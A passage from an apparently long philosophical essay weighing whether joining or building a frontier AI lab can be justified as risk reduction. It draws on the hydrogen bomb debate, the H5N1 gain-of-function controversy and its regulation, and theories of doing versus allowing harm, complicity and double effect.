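In the Soviet Union, Kapitsa lost the institute he directed in 1946 and spent years working at his country house. A scientist without his worldwide fame could have expected worse. Sakharov was still working on weapons in 1968, when he criticised Soviet policy in an essay published abroad. In the memoirs excerpted in Time's *Sakharov*, he says officials then kept him away from the weapons laboratory, which was "tantamount to being fired". A court sentenced a driver who had posted the essay to a friend to three years in a labour camp.

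Landau therefore had an excuse that neither Bethe nor Teller had. Fear of prison greatly reduces the blame for working on a bomb, especially for someone who stops once the danger to him has passed, though it makes the bomb no less dangerous.

### Would Stalin have matched American restraint?

Over lunch during the October meeting, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviets would build the Super if the United States did, but not otherwise. Bundy finds that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting Soviet restraint.

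Sakharov thought this hope was mistaken. In 1989 he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up under any circumstances. They would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of "stupidity or weakness", and pressed on either way. He thought American physicists had been unfair to Teller.

The dates support him. Gorelik reports that a Soviet group had been working on one design since 1946, that Tamm's group joined the effort in June 1948, and that Sakharov had invented a second design by that autumn. All this happened before the first Soviet atomic test and more than a year before Truman's decision. But Sakharov was a young physicist in 1948 and had no part in Stalin's deliberations. The Soviets were also partly reacting to American work. Their first design came from an American one that Fuchs had passed to them, and his report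 of April 1948 prompted Stalin to step up the programme. American restraint in October 1949 would have come too late to prevent this.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued for waiting without assuming any Soviet restraint. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he compares what happened with two alternatives in which America does not develop the Super but the Soviets pursue it anyway. The alternatives differ in how soon the Soviets succeed.

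| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **Most probable alternative** | Late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| **Worst plausible alternative** | Late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, America starts a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953. That bomb burned some fusion fuel but was no more powerful than a very large atomic bomb. The Americans need at most as long as they actually took after 1950, and probably less, because they have better computers and the results of the booster tests. Even in the worst case, the two countries are only months apart, and building a large arsenal after a first test takes several years. In the meantime, America has its stock of atomic bombs, including one with a yield of half a megaton.

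Sakharov's memoirs support part of this argument. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) uses them to show that the Soviets took three years to match the first American superbomb, not the ten months many had assumed. But the longer delay in York's most probable alternative is less certain. York thinks the American test of 1952 showed the Soviets that a better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues. Gorelik holds that Sakharov found the design independently, after his colleagues realised at the end of 1953 that their first approach was a dead end. If Gorelik is right, York's worst case may be closer to what would have happened.

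York also argued with hindsight. In 1952, Bethe and Teller had both seen the new design but still disagreed about how easily the Soviets could find it. Bethe called Teller's discovery largely accidental and warned that an openly intensified American effort would push the Soviets to work harder. Teller called it a slight modification of ideas from 1946, which Fuchs knew. Bundy finds York's argument persuasive technically but not politically, because any president who had held back would have suffered badly at home after a Soviet breakthrough.

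York and Sakharov can both be right. The Soviets may have been determined to build the bomb, as Teller's version of premise 2 requires, and the United States may still have been able to wait safely until they were closer to building it. In that case, premise 3 would have little support, because the United States would not have averted any disaster by building first.

Waiting might also have delayed the first superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York thought they were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the odds of an agreement at much less than even, but thought the chance was worth a small risk. Sakharov, however, dismissed the idea that the two countries could have agreed not to develop the bomb. Dean and Strauss had proposed finding out by secretly approaching Moscow before starting work, but neither government ever asked the other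 about an alternative.

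## Gain-of-function research: creating a danger in order to prevent it

Teller and Sakharov each feared that the other's country would have the hydrogen bomb alone. Some virologists have a similar fear of evolution, which might one day enable a bird flu virus that rarely infects people to spread easily among them. To learn beforehand how that could happen, they have made viruses that spread between mammals more easily than the wild ones do. Scientists call this gain-of-function research, a broad term for work that gives an organism new abilities. The disputed kind may make a virus more transmissible or deadly.

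Virologists who make the risk-reduction argument say that evolution, rather than a rival, will create the danger anyway. Opening a laboratory does not speed up evolution, so they need not worry about starting a race, as a careful AI lab must with its competitors. But evolution may never produce the virus in question, in which case the laboratory has created a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

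### The H5N1 experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 hardly ever spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases.

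That December, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions and changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full within months.

In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, and the American government published new rules for the work soon after it resumed, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Competing scientists can therefore stop together without a law, though it helped that there were few of them here and that they depended on the same public funders. They stopped to gain time to explain the work and let governments settle the rules, not because they had concluded it was wrong.

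### The claimed benefits

Defenders of the experiments usually cite better surveillance, better vaccines and better understanding of how pandemics begin.

If scientists know which genetic changes help a bird flu virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from poultry farms and give an early warning. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and prominent critic of the experiments, objected in Scientific American in 2015 that the effect of a change depends on the rest of the virus's genome in ways scientists barely understand. Methods for predicting pandemic risk had never identified a dangerous strain before a pandemic. Defenders can reply that poor forecasts are a reason for more research, and that even an uncertain warning helps officials choose which strains to prepare for. An early warning also depends on someone sampling the right farm in time.

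The experiments might also show vaccine manufacturers which strains to prepare for. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that other approaches would be safer and more effective at improving vaccines and surveillance. A faster way of making vaccines, for example, would help against any strain that appeared, including one nobody had predicted.

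Understanding is the benefit hardest to get another way. Before 2011 some scientists doubted that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and the experiments showed that it could. Safer studies of parts of a virus may not reveal what the whole virus can do. But a result in ferrets may not hold for people, and governments were preparing for an H5N1 pandemic before the experiments.

Lipsitch and Galvani take their ethical test from the Nuremberg Code, the principles of research ethics that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Under the code, researchers may risk human life only if the humanitarian benefits outweigh the risk and they cannot get those benefits more safely. Researchers must therefore compare an experiment with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. If a dangerous experiment would save 1,000 lives and a safer project with the same budget would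 save 900, taking the extra risk would save only 100 more lives.

### How likely a laboratory pandemic is

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year. They put the chance that a worker there would become infected at 0.2%, based on the accident record of American high-security laboratories, and the chance that such an infection would then spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1%.

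One estimate of the expected toll from gain-of-function research is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The top of the range assumes a 0.1% chance that a virus infects a third of the seven billion people then alive and kills 60% of those infected, or 1.4 billion people. The range is wide mostly because no one knows how deadly an altered virus would be in people.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied that his own laboratory could expect to cause such an event less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is at least three million times lower than the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

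The main disagreement is over which accidents count. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average accident rate across many laboratories and kinds of microbe. Fouchier considered the safeguards in Rotterdam, where staff work with animals in pairs, keep the virus inside closed cabinets, wear protective equipment and have a vaccine against H5N1. He also pointed out that American laboratories working with the most tightly controlled microbes had reported no accidental virus infections between 2004 and 2010.

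In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that if nobody has had an accident in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate could still be anything from zero to about 3/*n*. At a rate of 3/*n*, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no accidents. After 2,000 laboratory-years without an accident, the true rate could therefore be as high as 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier rejected. Accidental infections had also occurred in or from high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and laboratories around the world tend to under-report them.

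No accident record could support Fouchier's figure directly, because that would take about 100 billion laboratory-years without a pandemic. An estimate that small has to come from multiplying the probabilities that several safeguards fail, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A worker who hides an accident for fear of blame may defeat several safeguards at once.

The calculation might also be wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that it is wrong and that the true risk is at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the overall risk is about one in ten million a year, which is still low but over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere faced the same kind of doubt, but they could compare energy gained with energy lost, while a calculation about a laboratory has to include human error.

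Fouchier is right that an average can overstate the risk from an unusually careful laboratory. If his laboratory was 100 times safer than average, the expected toll would fall to between 20 and 14,000 deaths a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the benefit. Suppose natural flu pandemics kill 10 million people three times a century, or 300,000 a year. A laboratory whose findings reduced those deaths by 1% would save 3,000 lives a year. This would justify the risk at the lower end of the range but not at the upper end, and nobody has shown that the ferret experiments achieved even a 1% reduction.

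As at an AI lab, the people who know the safeguards best also have a stake in whether the research is judged acceptable. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted an impartial assessment of risks and benefits before any more of these experiments were done, as part of an international discussion not dominated by the people who perform or fund the work.

### The studies for the American government

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some of this research and commissioned studies of it. The pause covered experiments that might reasonably make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases that coronaviruses cause.)

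The consultancy Gryphon Scientific delivered a risk-benefit study of more than 1,000 pages. The study mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones that laboratories already handle, because data on accidents and human error were too poor to estimate the absolute risk reliably. It found that only a small part of gain-of-function research would add much to the danger, chiefly work that made a virus more transmissible, deadlier or better at evading immunity. The clearest near-term benefits were in vaccine production, while benefits to surveillance depended on advances elsewhere.

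These findings weaken a case against gain-of-function research in general, but they do little to defend the ferret experiments, which belong to the small part of the research that worried the critics. Comparing modified viruses with natural ones also doesn't establish whether the risk of handling the natural ones is acceptable. An experiment that doubles that risk may be fine if the risk is negligible, but not if it is large.

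The government also asked a philosopher, Michael Selgelid, for an ethical analysis. His *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) proposes judging a project by the importance of the health problem, the balance of benefits and risks, whether researchers have minimised the risks and can manage them, fairness, good governance, the quality of the evidence and international engagement. He treats acceptability as a matter of degree, so the worse a project does on these principles, the harder it is to justify.

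According to Selgelid, minimising risk includes asking whether less dangerous research would be equally beneficial. The answer depends heavily on how one describes the purpose of the research. The dangerous experiment may be the only way to find out whether a particular virus can become transmissible between ferrets, but there are many other ways to spend the money if the aim is to reduce deaths in the next flu pandemic. Because a researcher can pass the test by defining the question narrowly enough, reviewers should start from the public benefit and ask the researcher to show that answering the narrow question would contribute to it.

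### From review to prohibition

In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review. A panel at the parent department of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had to examine any proposal for work likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus before the NIH could fund it. One condition was that no feasible, equally effective and safer method could answer "the same question", which allowed the narrow definition. The panel reviewed only a few projects in its first years, partly because it depended on the funders to refer them.

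COVID-19 increased the pressure for stricter rules. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), concern about American-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 was one reason for a new policy in May 2024. The policy subjected more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the government would tell the public little about the risky projects.

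On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order pausing dangerous gain-of-function research. It gave officials 120 days to write new rules, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. NIH told researchers in June that it would consider no exceptions. Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026, in Chinese) reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which is less likely than influenza to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

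Officials took more than 14 months to publish the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work that makes a microbe more transmissible or more harmful, or that recreates an extinct one, if the result could seriously damage society. Borderline projects go to an independent review body whose members must have no conflicts of interest. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

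The policy describes some research as unacceptable "in any circumstance", yet under a footnote to the definition, officials are to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so it is unclear how absolute the ban is. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

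Other scientists think the ban itself is dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This is premise 3 again, since the society claims that staying out would raise the total risk. The claim is more convincing for some of the paused projects, such as the antibody studies Huxiu mentions, which have no direct connection to making a pathogen. Stopping those loses a possible treatment without removing much danger.

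The pause continued into late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the pause will end once the funding agencies have issued detailed guidance, due by mid-November, and the review body exists. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the flagged projects as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance.

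### Comparison with frontier AI

In both fields, a small group of experts creates a risk for people all over the world, almost none of whom agreed to it. Fouchier's staff had a vaccine against H5N1, which most of the public did not. Staff at a frontier AI lab have no comparable protection against an AI that kills everyone, so they share the danger equally with outsiders. They also earn much more than virologists do.

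Outsiders can check the virologists' claimed benefit by asking health agencies whether any agency used the ferret results to choose a vaccine strain or to cull a flock. They can also judge Anthropic's published safety research, but its claimed influence on its rivals is much harder to check. In both cases the largest benefit would be preventing a disaster, which would leave little evidence.

The American government stopped virus experiments in 2014 and 2025 mainly by refusing to pay for them. It could not stop Anthropic that way, because the company gets its money from investors and customers. Even in biology, the government has less power over research it does not fund. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow the rules, and officials acknowledge that a complete ban needs legislation. The policy also exempts purely computational research, including software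 for designing new organisms, unless it involves a foreign entity on an American list of concern.

Other countries can continue virus research that the United States stops, but premise 2 is still weaker here than in AI. A foreign team that makes a dangerous virus and publishes its findings does not gain a commercial lead over American researchers, who can keep up by reading the paper instead of making a virus of their own. An AI company that stops may lose customers, researchers and influence to a rival within months. This difference is probably one reason flu researchers were able to pause voluntarily for a year, while even a short delay at Anthropic made the news.

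The worst case is also larger in AI. The worst disaster in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would kill 1.4 billion people, leaving most of humanity alive. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, which works out at roughly 80 million expected deaths a year from the whole field. About 60 virus laboratories, each with the highest expected death toll in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, would match that. But their estimate, unlike Hubinger's, starts from recorded accidents.

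The parallel with AI is limited because hardly anyone wants a more transmissible flu virus for its own sake, so a government can ban its creation and keep most of virology. The AI models that worry researchers are the same ones that companies sell for programming, medicine and science, and banning them would mean losing those uses too. A virus experiment also has a definite end, after which the team can destroy the virus, while AI companies use each model to help build the next.

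The test of safer alternatives still applies to AI. A reviewer could ask a lab, as Selgelid would ask a virologist, which of its safety studies need a new, more powerful model and which could use existing ones. Studies that could use existing models justify employing safety researchers and giving them access to those models, but not training the next one. To justify that, the lab would have to name a safety question that could be answered only by studying the new model, or else fall back on the claim that it must keep up with its rivals to influence them.

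## Causing, enabling and allowing: how far each participant shares in the harm

In the hypothetical race among AI companies, the careful lab wins in a quarter of cases. Those cases add a 3% chance that the lab causes the disaster, but if the lab had stayed out, they would have added a 5% chance that a rival caused it. Someone who cares only about whether the disaster happens will call this an improvement. But people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it may prefer the 5% chance that a rival causes the disaster.

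### Starting a harm and standing by

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In the first, a driver hurrying to save five people does not stop for one person who will die without help. In the second, the driver can reach the five only by running over a person trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people think only the first rescue is permissible.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped, and they allow harm if they fail to stop it. Doing harm usually violates a right against interference, which Foot thinks is harder to override than a right to be helped. On this account, a lab whose system kills people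 has done harm, while a lab that chose not to build such systems has at most allowed it.

Foot also counts removing a barrier, which she calls enabling, as a way of allowing harm. On this view, a company that lobbied away a safety rule would only have allowed a disaster that the rule would have prevented. A case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan makes this hard to accept. Someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and an enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to have killed the jumper. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling as a separate category. In their view, people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

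Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that an agent does harm, rather than allowing it, when the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action rather than an inaction. The action can be the agent's own or that of an object serving the agent's purposes. Suppose passengers could stop their train before it hits someone on the track, but let it run on because they want to reach their destination. Quinn thinks they kill that person, although they took no action themselves. By the same test, a company that left a dangerous AI running because it needed the revenue would be doing harm.

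Quinn defends the distinction by arguing that without it, a person's body would not be their own. If others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would seem "to belong to the human community". Frances Howard-Snyder objects that giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also give him some say, so the argument does not show what is special about rights against interference.

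Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, thinks we must know what the distinction between doing and allowing harm is before we can tell whether it matters. On her account, people do harm when their behaviour is part of the sequence that reaches the victim, and allow it when their behaviour is only a background condition. Doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, but a duty never to allow harm would intrude on everyone else by putting their bodies and belongings at others' disposal. So people need protection against harm and also some freedom not to prevent it. This is a good argument for abstainers, since it suggests that researchers have no duty to join a lab even if doing so would make it slightly safer.

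Some philosophers think the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight of its own. James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn can accept this, because he claims that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and neither man has any justification. An unjustified failure to prevent a disaster might likewise be as bad as causing one.

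Jonathan Bennett argues that people do harm, roughly, when most of the other ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow it when most would not. The number of alternatives hardly seems to matter morally, and Bennett thinks killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. Ease of avoidance still counts against a lab in many cases, since declining to train a model is much easier than stopping every rival from training one. Kagan criticises tests that depend on what would have happened without the agent. A king who refuses food to his starving brother merely lets him die, even if the brother would have inherited the throne and lived had the king never existed.

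People's verdicts may also depend on wording. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred a plan that would save 200 for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the same plan was described as one in which 400 would die, 22% chose it. An AI company can similarly describe itself as removing two percentage points of risk or as running a 3% risk of its own. Frances Kamm replies that the distinction between causing and allowing harm still holds when everyone faces a loss. In her example, a driver taking five people to get an anti-venom they will soon need must not run over someone blocking the road, even though all six stand to lose their lives.

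### Whether 3% can be worse than 5%

With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of everyone dying by two percentage points saves 160 million lives in expectation. To a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, it does not matter whose system would have killed them. Someone who rejects consequentialism can agree, since Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, holds that killing can be wrong in itself and that everyone should still want as little of it as possible, whoever does it.

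Someone who accepts the distinction could give extra weight to harm that the lab itself causes. If causing a disaster is *w* times as hard to justify as allowing one, the lab may enter only if 3*w* is less than 5, or *w* is below about 1.7. Foot's driver may not kill one person to save five, which suggests that *w* is at least 5. The lab could then enter only if its own risk was below 4%, a fifth of its rivals' 20%. The limit would be stricter if the lab's entry made its rivals hurry.

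The distinction between causing and allowing harm may not carry the same weight in every case, however. Many people who agree with Foot about the driver think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Kamm points out that it would be wrong for the bystander to turn it from five people onto five others, so the distinction still seems to matter there, but less. Unlike the bystander, who redirects an existing threat, a lab builds another dangerous system and hopes to finish before its rival.

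Everyone on Earth faces the risk from the lab's rivals, and everyone's risk falls if the lab enters, so the lab is not sacrificing some people to save others. Quinn's worry about using one person for the greater needs of others has much less force here, although the lab still has not asked anyone's permission.

Giving special weight to every chance of doing harm would also be absurd. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill note that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so we would have to do as little as possible. People who think doing harm is worse than allowing it need some way to exclude such remote effects, but hardly any reasonable limit would exclude a foreseen 3% chance of human extinction.

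Many of them also accept that, past some threshold, one may do harm to prevent something far worse. Gardner argues that any wrong could be justified in some imaginable case. He thinks a captive must fly a plane into a skyscraper if the kidnappers will otherwise have fifty planes flown into fifty skyscrapers.

In this example, extinction is at stake whether or not the lab builds its system. The lab accepts 240 million expected deaths from its own system to prevent 400 million from a rival's. If the threshold is a net number of lives saved, 160 million is surely enough. If it is a ratio of harm prevented to harm done, the lab's is only five to three, compared with at least fifty to one in Gardner's case. Someone who would kill one person to save a million could still refuse to kill three million to save five million. A ratio threshold seems closer to why people make exceptions, so high stakes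 alone do not justify the lab, which also needs to be much safer than its rivals.

### Harm that others would have caused anyway

Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz made no difference to whether the prisoner died, but he is still a murderer, and Hans's availability does not make Franz's act any less wrong.

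She also gives a counterexample to Bennett's account. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so on Bennett's account he seems merely to have allowed it. By the same reasoning, a lab that destroyed the world just ahead of an equally dangerous rival would seem merely to have allowed the destruction.

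Bennett replies that Sassan may have made Victor die earlier. Howard-Snyder can adjust the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment, but the timing is unlikely to match so exactly between AI companies. A lab that cannot prevent the disaster can still affect when it happens. If one lab causes extinction two years before a rival would have, eight billion people each lose two years, or 16 billion years of life in total.

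Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that someone else would make the sale if he didn't. The dealer's sale prevents a competitor's, but Gardner argues that he cannot simply subtract one from the other. He has to justify his own sale, and he may cite the competitor's only if he sold the weapons in order to prevent it, which most arms dealers cannot honestly claim.

A researcher who joins a careful lab to keep a more reckless rival from causing a disaster can offer that aim as a defence. A colleague who joined for the pay and only later thought of the rivals could not use it to defend the original decision, though it might become a reason for staying. Even when the aim is sincere, the defence fails if the lab does not make the world safer.

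### What makes someone an accomplice

Few people at a lab would cause a disaster alone, so the theory of complicity matters more for most of them. Gardner thinks that principals, who commit the wrong themselves, and accomplices both contribute causally to it, but that accomplices do so through the principal. For example, someone who hires a killer causes the death without doing the killing.

This raises a difficulty about unnecessary help, since someone who lends tools to a burglar who could have broken in without them seems to have made no difference. Gardner answers that the lender contributed to the burglary that took place, even if another would have taken place without the tools. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* similarly argues that an act can be a cause even when the result did not depend on it. If two labs released systems on the same day, and either alone would have killed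 everyone, both labs would have caused the extinction.

Kutz (2007), replying to Gardner, argues that people can be complicit in wrongs "without making a difference to the occurrence of those wrongs". He holds that people share responsibility for what they join in doing. His best-known example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference, yet each crew joined in destroying the city. Kutz's view explains why one engineer in a lab of 2,000 cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the other 1,999, but it may also implicate people whose work there reduces the danger.

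Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat blame for complicity as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the main wrong is, how far the accomplice is responsible for helping, how much the help contributes and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone who knowingly and voluntarily contributes to a wrong is complicit even without sharing that purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, lists further components of the contribution, including how close it is to the wrong, whether it is reversible and whether the person helped to plan the wrong.

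Lepora and Goodin call one component centrality. To measure it, they weight each way the wrong could come about by its probability, then work out what share of the total requires the accomplice's act. If 30% of the total probability of a dangerous model being finished comes from ways that need a certain researcher's work, that researcher's centrality is 30%. A replaceable researcher has lower centrality, so on this view replaceability reduces blame without removing it.

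### Four people at one lab

If the risk-reduction argument succeeds for a lab, the lab does no wrong by building, and its staff have nothing to be complicit in. Suppose instead that the argument fails and the lab, with the help of four people, wrongly exposes everyone to a risk of extinction by training its next model.

| | Contribution | Knowledge of the danger | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining researcher** | Builds the model, though colleagues could take over | High | To make a more capable model |
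| **Alignment researcher** | Makes the model safer and easier to sell | High | To prevent a disaster |
| **Recruiter** | Finds the people who build it | Moderate | To fill the posts |
| **Early investor** | Paid for the lab's first models | Low at the time | To make a profit |

The pretraining researcher's work is closest to the wrong. In Lepora and Goodin's 2017 summary of their book, people who carry out a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility. If the researcher is a principal, they can no more use being replaceable as an excuse than Franz can use Hans. But Gardner allows that the principal can be a group, with its members as accomplices. If the company is the principal and the researcher an accomplice, Lepora and Goodin's measure of centrality applies, and being replaceable reduces the researcher's blame. How much blame the researcher bears therefore depends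 a good deal on whether we think the company or its staff builds the model.

The theories disagree most about the alignment researcher. On Kutz's view, it is hard for her to escape responsibility if she has joined the project of building the model, although she could reply that her project is to make it safe. Gardner would consider her justification before calling her an accomplice, and she may not be one if she took the job to avert a worse disaster and had good reason to expect to succeed. For Lepora and Goodin, she can be to blame even though she does not share the company's purpose, but stronger reasons in favour of her work may outweigh this. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that the act which makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy, which leaves less room for compromise.

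The commercial value of her methods could determine whether her work raises or lowers the total risk. Suppose the methods lower her lab's own risk from 12% to 10%, but the extra sales make rivals hurry and raise their risk from 20% to 21%. The total then rises from 18% to 18.25%. If she publishes the methods and the rivals' risk falls to 19%, the total falls to 16.75%. She may be unable to tell which will happen, and it would be harsh to treat her as knowingly contributing to a wrong if she honestly expects the lower figure.

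The recruiter acts through other people's free decisions, as does a person who hires a killer, and Gardner does not think that this breaks the causal chain. A recruiter who fills 20 posts that would otherwise have stayed empty may contribute more than any one of the people hired, but contributes very little if every post already has plenty of good applicants. The size of the contribution matters less on Kutz's view, because the recruiter has joined the project either way.

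The early investor may have contributed the most. If no one else would have funded the lab, it might never have existed, and selling the shares later would not take the money back from the lab. But someone who bought shares years ago and never spoke to the founders has hardly joined in building anything, so Kutz may judge the investor more leniently than Gardner does. The investor's responsibility depends most on what the founders said when they asked for the money. An investor who heard them warn of human extinction can't plead ignorance.

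### Whether some things are never to be built

Some critics of the labs reject this kind of weighing. In an online exchange about Anthropic, one critic argued that racing to build something with a substantial chance of killing everyone crosses a moral line, whatever rivals are doing. By the critic's analogy, if several people plan to murder Bob, that doesn't permit anyone to try to murder him by a method slightly less likely to succeed. The critic accepted that moral rules can have exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, but denied that other people breaking a rule justifies an exception.

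The critic defended such rules by their consequences, on the grounds that people are bad at predicting the effects of harmful acts and easily believe that their own case is special. A general who assumes that war is inevitable will never feel responsible for starting one. The evidence on bias supports this argument, because an employee with valuable shares could most easily go wrong in estimating how rivals will react, and a rule against building does not require that estimate.

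The defender replied that if only one company could cause extinction, it would be highly reckless for that company to build the technology, since it could remove the danger by stopping. But the defender argued that no single lab can remove the danger this way. Ordinary rules against harm developed where doing nothing usually leaves people safe, whereas here everyone may die even if the careful lab stays out. The defender compared this to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who is likely to die without it. Similarly, if two political parties both want a genocide, it may be right to found a third that attracts some of the same supporters and steers them away from genocide.

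The critic answered that a surgeon may not operate on someone who has not agreed, and that nobody should found a third party that also wants a genocide merely because its leaders are wiser. This is a strong objection to a lab that only promises to be more careful with the same technology, but a weaker one to someone who joins an existing lab to stop its models from escaping control, because that person need not add another competitor to the race.

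A fixed limit on risk also has to be above zero, because nearly every technology carries some tiny chance of catastrophe and a ban on all risk would forbid too much. A 10% limit would allow a lab with a 9% risk to build but not one with a 12% risk, though nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. This imprecision is a reason to stay well below the limit, and an estimate of 10% or more for the whole field gives little assurance that any lab is below it.

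Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, acknowledges that a job at a harmful institution could be impermissible even if it had good consequences. He still thinks some people he knows are right to work at such places, but this view rests on an intuition, and he says it counts against a blanket rule only if the intuition is reliable. A defender of the rule would reply that people need it most when they are judging their friends.

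## Whether the danger is a means or a side effect

A frontier lab that caused a disaster would not have meant to. Many people think this counts in its favour, and the doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to explain how much. Under the doctrine, harm is easier to justify as a side effect than when someone intends it.

### The conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a traditional wording by the theologian Joseph Mangan. A person may do something with both a good and a bad effect if:

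1. the act is not wrong in itself;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. there is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that people who cause harm as a side effect must try to minimise it, even if this means taking more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit. What counts as minimising depends on the alternatives. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain with a drug that may hasten death. Once doctors can control the pain without that risk, they can no longer justify the risk as a side effect of relieving pain.

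The doctrine goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who thought that a private person must never intend to kill. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, he argues that self-defence can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker. The killing is lawful if the defender intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs.

Modern philosophers usually explain the doctrine with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten an enemy government into surrendering. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. Most people who accept the doctrine think only the tactical bomber can be acting permissibly. If all the civilians escaped unhurt, the tactical bomber's plan would still work, but the terror bomber's would probably fail. The demonstration that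 Franck's committee proposed in 1945 was meant to frighten Japan into surrender without using anyone's death to do it.

### What a lab needs from a dangerous model

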